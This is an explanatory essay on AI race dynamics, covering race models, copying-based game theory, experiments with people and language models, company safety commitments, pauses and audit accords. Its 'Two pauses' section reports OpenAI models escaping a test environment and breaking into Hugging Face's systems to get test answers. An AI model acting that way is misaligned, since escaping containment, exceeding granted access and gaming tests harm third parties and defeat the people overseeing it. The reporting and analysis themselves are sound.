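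Under a common rule that delays all three labs equally, nobody's odds of the prize change and the whole gain in safety counts. A month is then worth taking if it raises the chance of survival by 0.25 percent. Gan writes *V* for the value of a month, *r* for the monthly discount rate, κ for how sensitive the prize is to a head start, and π for the prize's share of everything the labs could end up with. The conditions for accepting another month are

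common rule: *V* ≥ *r*

racing labs: *V* ≥ *nr* + κ(*n* − 1)π

With *n* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, these come to 0.25 percent under a common rule and 8.25 percent in a race. The racing labs therefore demand 33 times as much safety for each month.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
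| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even a research share of 0.06 percent allows some progress, because computing power that doubles every six months grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. For the same reason, halving research from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish by only about four months. The 69-month timeline would be the most profitable for the labs together. Gan leaves out everyone else's losses from a catastrophe, so the public might want the labs to go even slower, though it might also want the benefits of AI sooner.

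Gan fixed the safety share at 5 percent, so racing gives these labs less time to learn without making them cut their safety budgets. Safety knowledge builds up month by month. By the end of an 18-month race, it has reduced the hazard to about 21 percent of what it would be without that knowledge, and after 69 months to about 0.3 percent. Safety research here includes both finding dangers and fixing them, so the model can't show how much of the lost learning is harm research. It does show how a lab could keep its researchers, pay them well, and still release each new model before they had found out much about the last one.

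### The prize or the shared danger?

Gan's racing labs go too fast for two reasons. They compete for the prize, and each ignores the danger its haste creates for its rivals, which is two-thirds of the total danger from that haste. The second reason is an externality, like the damage Birch does to Alder's reputation.

How much each reason explains depends on which one Gan removes first. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the labs take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent. That closes 91 percent of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, while the contest for the prize continues, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest afterwards then closes only 39 percent of the gap.

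The order matters because the two reasons multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as though every private gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. Either reason alone would keep the research share far below 50 percent. Without the contest, the labs would spend 0.33 percent on research, and if they counted all the danger but still competed, they would spend 3.1 percent.

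Gan repeated the exercise for a race in which going at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

| | 75% chance at full speed | 25% chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap that closes if the contest ends first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if it ends only after labs count all the danger | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

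So the prize is a larger cause than the shared danger if AI is very dangerous, but a smaller one, on average, if AI is less dangerous. Quoting only the 91 percent figure gives the highest of six possible answers.

### One careful lab, more labs and full openness

In Gan's main case, if one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar share. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

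An 18-point drop in the chance of catastrophe is a lot for one company to achieve, though far less than a common rule would achieve. But the company gives up nearly all its chance of winning, and it would gain by speeding up again at any time. A promise by all three labs to keep to 0.06 percent would also fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. In their model, according to UChicago Harris, if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one lab slows down slightly depends on the number of labs and the size of the prize. With two labs, the other always slows down too. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's own business, and with four it has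 to be worth more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, they speed up, because a rival's restraint makes the prize easier to win. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between slowing down and speeding up, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. Since the size of the prize for real AI companies is unknown, nobody can be sure how their rivals would respond.

More labs make the race worse in nearly every version. Two labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. Four or five labs spend 95 percent, everything except the safety share, and the chance is 81 percent. In this comparison, Gan divided a fixed total danger among the labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, a lab in a crowded race may do less capability research, but the total risk still rises with each lab from one to five.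 Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided a fixed stock of resources, while Gan gave every new lab its own computing power, so it is somewhat reassuring that they reached the same conclusion about crowding.

Complete openness has the opposite effect. Suppose every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so they always have equally good models. No lab can get ahead, so the contest ends. And because one lab's discovery moves every lab forward, each lab has to weigh all the danger its discovery creates. The labs then choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule, without anyone forcing them to.

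This result is hard to use. A lab that publishes a few months late has a head start for those months, and a lab that keeps some work secret has a reason to hurry. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. The result is about publishing capability findings, not findings of harm. If Alder publishes its sleep study, Birch can use it for free, but the two still compete for the phone deal.

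### Audits without a speed limit

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a voluntary agreement to have their safety controls checked, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before.

Audits could still make the race safer if they led labs to do more safety research. Gan tested this by raising the share of computing power that every lab used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent. The racing labs responded by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which left none for customers. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 percent. It would have been 4 percent with the same safety share and a common rule on speed. If audits instead made each month of safety research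 more productive, the labs would also go faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

As Gan says, this limits what audits can do. But these labs kept at least about two-thirds of the benefit even while racing harder, so requiring more research would still do some good in a race. Gan didn't model whether audits work or whether the companies would act on what auditors found.

A lab can also do safety research without taking resources from its work on new models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take extra computing power for safety from either capability research or its customers. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any new level of capability. In the model, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less dangerous case. The best rule Gan tested that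 also cut capability research reduced the chance by at most one percentage point more.

Harm research that needs only computers and staff may therefore reduce a lab's sales without slowing it down. A lab that skipped this research could not reasonably blame the race. It would have a better excuse for skipping tests that must finish before a release, because taking computing power from customers cannot shorten a three-month trial with real users.

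### What the numbers rest on

None of these probabilities is a measurement. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them an illustrative scenario. The labs' 50 percent research share is also an assumption, and Gan set the strength of the contest at the level that would make racing labs choose it. The model therefore can't be evidence that AI labs are racing for a prize. It shows how strong the contest would have to be if they were racing that fast for the reasons Gan describes.

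For some inputs, no contest of any strength makes 50 percent a stable choice:

- a full-speed race shorter than about 13 months
- a full-speed chance of catastrophe below about 11.8 percent
- a chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent after a year's pause for safety research at the start (Gan's main case assumes 40 percent)
- more than about 79 percent of the hazard coming from having capable models at all, as opposed to improving them quickly

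Two of these limits are uncomfortably close to what people expect. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of this period run from 9 to 18 months. When Gan kept the contest at its original strength and shortened the race to 9 or 12 months, the labs raced at the maximum of 95 percent, and removing the contest first still closed about 91 percent of the gap. So the contest still matters in a short race, even though the method of fitting it fails there.

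The limit on danger is more of a problem for the claim that the prize drives the race. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are for AI in general, and a race at full speed ought to be more dangerous. But if the chance at full speed were only 10 percent, impatience and the shared danger would push labs beyond a 50 percent research share even without a prize. When the contest is removed first, its share of the gap drops from 69 to 35 percent as the assumed chance falls from 25 to 15 percent, and reaches zero at an assumed chance of 11.8 percent.

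Gan's labs also earn nothing from customers during the race. Real labs need that income, and a better model immediately brings in more, which gives them another reason to hurry. On the other hand, real labs can change their pace when they see what their rivals are doing, and Gan's labs can't.

The most important assumption for harm research is that labs learn something useful during the extra months of delay. When Gan set safety learning to zero, each month of delay only added another month of living with dangerous models, so the racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. A rule that delayed every lab by a year would be worth little if the labs learned nothing about safety in that year.

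## How skipping spreads from firm to firm

An industry can stop doing harm research even if none of its managers works out that skipping it is profitable. Managers may copy whichever rival made the most money last year, or money, staff and customers may move to the companies that skip, without any company changing its behaviour. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain how behaviour spreads among animals, can model both processes. Unlike the race models above, it doesn't assume that firms calculate which strategy is best for them.

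### Copying a richer rival

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used a common rule for copying. A firm that earns *x* looks at a rival that earns *y*, and adopts the rival's practice with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(*y* − *x*)))

Here β measures how strongly firms respond to profit. If β is zero, a firm has a 50% chance of copying a rival regardless of profit, and if β is very large, it always copies a richer rival and never a poorer one.

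In the payoffs above, when only Alder studies, it earns $3.5 million a year and Birch earns $11.5 million, a difference of $8 million. With β = 0.1, Alder copies Birch and starts skipping with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69 percent, while Birch copies Alder's research with probability 31 percent. If Alder copies Birch, its profit doubles to $7 million, so the change looks like a success. Each app would earn $8 million if both studied, but neither firm can learn this by observing other apps, because none is earning $8 million.

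Copying can spread skipping even when firms that calculated their own payoffs would choose not to skip. This would be the case if each skipped study cost both apps 6. If Birch then skips by mistake, it earns 7 and Alder loses 1. The gap between them is still 8 because both apps bear the same shared loss, so Alder is as likely to copy Birch as before. If Alder does copy Birch, it will lose 2 instead of 1.

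A firm can copy only what it sees its rivals do. Alder can see Birch's release dates and perhaps its profits, but not whether Birch ran a study. Alder may copy the release dates and then find that it has no time for a three-month study. It may also guess wrong about Birch, as Zuckerberg may have done about Apple. The journal version of the 2019 paper, *To Regulate or Not*, similarly argues that the belief that an AI race is under way can produce a real one, whether or not the belief is true.

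### Growing faster than a careful rival

The second route works even if nobody can see who does harm research. Suppose Alder and Birch each start with $100 million of staff, equipment and other assets, and reinvest everything they earn. Alder always does the research and grows by 3.5 percent a year, while Birch always skips it and grows by 11.5 percent. If those rates last, Birch will own 68 percent of the two firms' combined assets after ten years and 82 percent after twenty. Alder never cuts its research or loses money, but most of the industry's products now come from a company that doesn't study their harms.

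Real investors and employees could speed this up by moving to Birch. It would go more slowly if Alder's owners had other money to invest in the firm. The shared loss doesn't slow Birch's gain on Alder, since it lowers both firms' profits. A loss would slow that gain only if it fell more heavily on the firm that skipped the research.

### A race in which developers copy each other

Han and colleagues put their copying rule into a model of a race between AI developers. Two developers at a time work through a fixed number of rounds. A safe developer pays 1 each round for precautions. An unsafe one pays nothing and works *s* times as fast (1.5 in the main example). The market pays 4 a round, which the two divide according to speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. But an unsafe developer has a chance *p* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023),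 which restates the model, describes unsafe play as skipping some tests to save time. That is close to skipping harm research, although "safe" also covers mitigation.

The simulated population has 100 developers. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their current rival's last move. Developers tend to adopt the strategies of those who earn more, and occasionally one tries something new.

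In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is so large that everything else hardly matters. What a developer expects to earn per round of time, as a multiple of the prize divided by the number of rounds, is then roughly:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Which strategy spreads by copying depends on which row has the larger sum, since that strategy earns more when the population is evenly split. The safe row has the larger sum if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, the two limits are 33 and 78 percent, which gives three zones:

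| Chance of disaster | Better for developers | What spreads | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | All unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 33% to 78% | All safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| Above 78% | All safe | Safe | Compliance |

In the simulations, unsafe developers took over when the chance of disaster was 60 percent, and the two safer strategies took over when it was 90 percent.

Only the dilemma zone is a trap. It is a prisoner's dilemma up to 67 percent and a stag hunt between 67 and 78 percent. Unsafe play spreads even in the stag hunt, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one earns almost nothing and others don't copy it. Copying can therefore ruin an industry even when reliable assurances might have saved it.

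With more than two developers in each race, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears. A bigger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins.

### When unsafe play is worth having

In the innovation zone, unsafe play wins and the developers are better off for it. With a 10 percent chance of disaster, two unsafe developers earn 1.35 times as much as two safe ones because they reach the prize sooner, so a rule that made them both safe would cut their earnings by about a quarter. Han and colleagues conclude that in a short race, regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone, since it changes nothing in the compliance zone and does harm in the innovation zone.

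Han and colleagues found that developers can also be too cautious in very long races, where the prize is so distant that the market's payment each round matters more. If nobody checks for unsafe work, two safe developers earn 1 a round each and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the risk of a disaster that wipes out their earnings. Both do better with unsafe work whenever *p* is below 50 percent, yet safe strategies can take over at some of those risks. Han and colleagues think governments should encourage more risk-taking in such cases.

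This is a useful warning, but "better" here means better for the developers, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. In one version, a disaster also hurts the other developers in the race, and the limits for short races stay the same, but no version includes the users. If outsiders lost as much from each disaster as the developer does, unsafe play would be worth having only if the chance of disaster was below 17 percent, half the earlier limit. For an app that mostly harms teenagers, the limit could be lower still.

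A regulator also has to know the chance of disaster to tell which zone an industry is in, and estimating that chance requires harm research. The argument against over-regulation therefore applies much more strongly to a rule that slows every product than to one that requires a quick study first. The answer may also differ from product to product because "the AI race" is hundreds of races with different goals, as The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* points out.

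*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2019 work, lists what such models still leave out. Most assume that the winner takes all, though AI companies with different prices and specialities may coexist. They also ignore users, whose trust or distrust could change how much firms gain from speed.

### People in the race

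Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played the part of a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round both chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points:

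| | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points earned during the rounds.

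| Maximum risk | Expected points if both are always safe | Expected points if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they weren't. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often than the others. The researchers had also measured participants' taste for risk beforehand by letting them choose among six gambles, but it didn't predict their choices in the experiment.

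Choosing Unsafe every time was a poor plan in the two riskier groups, but choosing it once was tempting. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe only once against someone who always chose Safe would win by half a step, with about a 7 percent chance of losing everything. That player would average about 103 points, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout.

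The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so.

Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses, and they describe the results as associations, not proof of cause.

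The experiment gives little support to the idea that people copy whoever earns most. Each participant ran only one race and couldn't see the results of other races, so they could copy their rival's moves but couldn't look for successful players elsewhere to copy. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population that copies success. When the simulated players responded strongly to earnings, they were nearly always unsafe at 60 percent risk and almost never at 90, whereas real people behaved the same at both levels. The simulation fitted real behavior best when β, the strength of the response to earnings, was 0.01. At that value, a player who sees someone earning 10 points more copies them about 52 percent of the time, barely above chance.

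### Language models in the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 players per model with the 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
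| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but the rival's last move was a much weaker predictor of its choices. When the researchers trained a program to predict each choice, that move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people on this measure, at 51 percent, though it chose Unsafe less than half as often as people did. Some models also responded to risk far more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

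People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of only two patterns, both starting with two safe choices.

When the researchers told a model that its company's executive was bold about risk instead of cautious, its rate of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If several companies used the same model to plan their releases, their decisions might be more alike than those of human managers, and might depend mostly on the instructions the companies gave it.

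It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and worked out expected payoffs only 17 percent. An unsafe choice by such a model may therefore be an arithmetic mistake. The model's choices also changed when the researchers told a different story around the same rules.

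### From a £2 prize to a company

The participants had little money at stake. They received £2 for taking part and another £2 if they won the race, and no round was worth more than five pence. An executive might be more careful with a billion dollars at stake, or more reckless if a late product could get them fired. A company also has lawyers, a board and staff whose job is to raise objections, while each participant decided alone, within two minutes.

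Small experimental games are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. In this experiment, players often made unsafe choices even when two careful players would have done far better than two careless ones. None of them had shareholders, and a taste for gambling didn't predict who took risks. This kind of behaviour therefore doesn't require greedy investors or unusually bold founders, though both may make it worse.

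The experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. People might have chosen Unsafe nearly as often alone, since it always paid more in that round. The unsafe choices also hurt no one outside the race. Some people would be less willing to risk a stranger's health than their own £2, and others more willing.

Participants also saw their rival's last move, score and risk. The clearest result was that unsafe choices followed a rival's unsafe choices, but this is hard to apply to harm research because rivals can't see it.

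The game can't test whether skipping spreads through growth, because a player who earned more points didn't get a larger share of the next race. Evidence that it does would have to come from the history of real industries, and Meta, which grew while it studied harm, is at least one case against it.

The experiment differs most from Alder's position in that every player knew the risk from the start, as the teams did in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A closer experiment would hide the risk, let players learn it by giving up a round's progress, and keep secret which of them had done so.

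## Why voluntary restraint gives way

A company that wants out of a race can promise to hold back. Suppose Alder publicly promises to study every new feature for harm, whatever Birch does. With the original payoffs, Alder would still earn $3.5 million a year more by skipping the studies, so it will keep its promise only if the lost trust from breaking it would cost more than that. The loss is unlikely to be that large, because few users know about the studies and Alder can drop them quietly.

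Alder could instead promise to study as long as Birch does, which can work better than an unconditional promise. Suppose Birch makes the same promise, and breaking it costs either app $5 million. If both study, each earns $8 million, while an app that cheats now earns $11.5 million minus the $5 million penalty, or $6.5 million. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which both will study if each is confident enough that the other will. But if Birch skips, Alder can skip too and earn $7 million instead of $3.5 million. With these figures, Alder should study only if it thinks Birch is more than 70 percent likely to study.

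AI companies have made promises individually and jointly, some with such a condition and some without. Most concern safeguards or speed. The harm research they cover is mainly the tests a company runs before it trains or releases a model.

### Promises by a single company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and decides what safeguards they need. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it said that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. So following the policy had probably required little of the company beyond running the tests.

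In a post about the revision, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

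The public admission is useful because it would at least let rivals and customers know. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the other conditions, and a single careless release by a rival could lower the standard at OpenAI too. If every developer had such a clause and promised only to stay a little more careful than the least careful one, standards across the industry could fall to just above that developer's.

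The clause covers safeguards, which are mitigation, and gives OpenAI no explicit reason to stop looking for dangers when a rival stops. But speed still affects how OpenAI looks for them. It wrote in the same post that it was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, alongside slower expert studies.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made an exception for a rival's carelessness only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), blamed a "collective action problem." It argued that if one developer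 paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Besides competition from rivals, Anthropic (2026) blamed the rewrite on a political climate hostile to regulation and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. According to the research organisation RAND, one security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic had also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low,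 but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models become available before such studies finish.

That is the clearest account from inside an AI company of a race making harm research less useful. The race made the trial's answer out of date, even though nobody at Anthropic cancelled the trial. Without a clear answer, Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies to act.

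The rewritten policy has an appendix on competitors. Its promises apply to highly capable models, and they depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no rival will soon catch up | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every close rival can argue this strongly | To match or beat their safety, delaying if necessary |
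| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay |
| A close rival is careless | No specific promise |

The last row describes a trap, and it is also where a promise would hurt a company most. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other cases. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but nobody can hold it to that statement of intent.

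The second row works like Alder's conditional promise and has the same weakness. Anthropic needs strong evidence about *all* its close competitors and admits that it often won't have enough information. If it had five close competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be 33 percent.

Anthropic made more promises about research while making fewer about pausing development. Under the new policy, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, whatever its rivals do. Voluntary restraint seems to last longest when a company gives up little by it. This fits the apps' payoffs, since a report takes staff time, while a pause can lose a company its lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's, and Anthropic put its stricter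 protections against chemical and biological weapons in place in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost.

### Two pauses

Companies sometimes stop without waiting for others. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, and they broke in to get the test answers, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A later Axios article, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, says the pause covered parts of the work on OpenAI's most advanced models.

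Neither Altman nor OpenAI seems to have said how long the restraint lasted, but it was short or narrow enough for OpenAI to release GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, within about two months of the disclosure. OpenAI said that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in the attack, and it deactivated the research prototype that had.

This was real unilateral restraint, but OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to stop. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI would bear part of the damage from another escape. A danger that mostly hurts other people would be a harder test of restraint. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. If the report is right, the company acted on those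 warnings only after an accident.

Outside experts also told Fortune that the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July. When a company decides for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept its promise.

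Anthropic announced a pause of its own on November 30, stopping the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

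A company that pauses general release loses sales but can keep developing its models, so this is a smaller concession than stopping training. This pause is too recent for anyone to know whether it will last if a rival releases something better. Still, together with OpenAI's pause, it is evidence against the claim that no AI company can ever slow down alone. These companies have some of the slack that Alexander described, at least for a few weeks.

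### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that the world might need to buy time, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

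A copy of the list made that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. More than 1,300 had signed by August 4, according to a congressman's endorsement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

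Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count of signatures from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

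A rival would gain nothing by ignoring the statement, because its signatories had not promised to do anything. The lack of commitments is probably why so many could sign. Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the statement, thinks its drafters said about as much as they could without losing important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, called the statement "softpedaling."

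Their request is sensible, though, because tools for verifying a slowdown would let competitors check on each other, which Alder and Birch can't do. These tools would help less with harm research in general. An inspector may be able to count the chips a company uses for training, but has to read a study to know whether it was honest.

The appeals grew stronger in September, when Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His company released GPT-6 Astra within about a week of this warning. That is what one would expect of someone who believes he is in a trap, though a cynic would call it hypocrisy.

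### The White House accord

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
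2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The first layer is partly harm research, so this is a joint promise to study harms as well as mitigate them. The promise covers potentially catastrophic dangers but not ordinary ones such as lost sleep or lost jobs.

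Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Gan points out that it also sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI. A signatory that ignored it would save the cost of the controls and pay no fine. Its rivals might not notice, because the auditors report to the company's own board. For Alder and Birch, an audit helps only if its result reaches the other app soon enough to affect what that app does.

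The signatories disagreed with the White House about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start." David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### What rivals may agree on

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Such meetings between competitors can make broken promises easier to spot, but they also tend to raise concerns under competition law.

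US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are hardest on rivals who fix prices or limit what they sell. Alder and Birch could probably agree to share the cost of one sleep study, but if they agreed that neither would release a new feature for three months, they would look much more like a cartel, since both would be holding back something customers want. Good intentions may not protect them, because in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, rejecting the argument that such bidding endangered public safety.

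Competition law deliberately keeps firms in some traps, such as price wars. But the same methods can end a harmful trap or a useful one. Watching a rival closely and punishing it for cheating would help Alder and Birch keep up their research, but it would also help a cartel keep its prices high.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from testing together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when doing so is demonstrably beneficial. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, antitrust experts asked the agencies to cover AI collaborations and to bring back safe harbours, meaning conduct the agencies say in advance they won't normally challenge.

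Rivals may lawfully join in asking the government for a rule that binds them all. This may be one reason the signatories of Pacing the Frontier addressed the US government instead of one another. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed it, named antitrust as one difficulty in coordinating a slowdown.

However, the law is a poor excuse for skipping harm research. It restricts agreements between firms, and Alder doesn't need an agreement with Birch to study its own app or publish what it finds.

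### Could the companies just stop?

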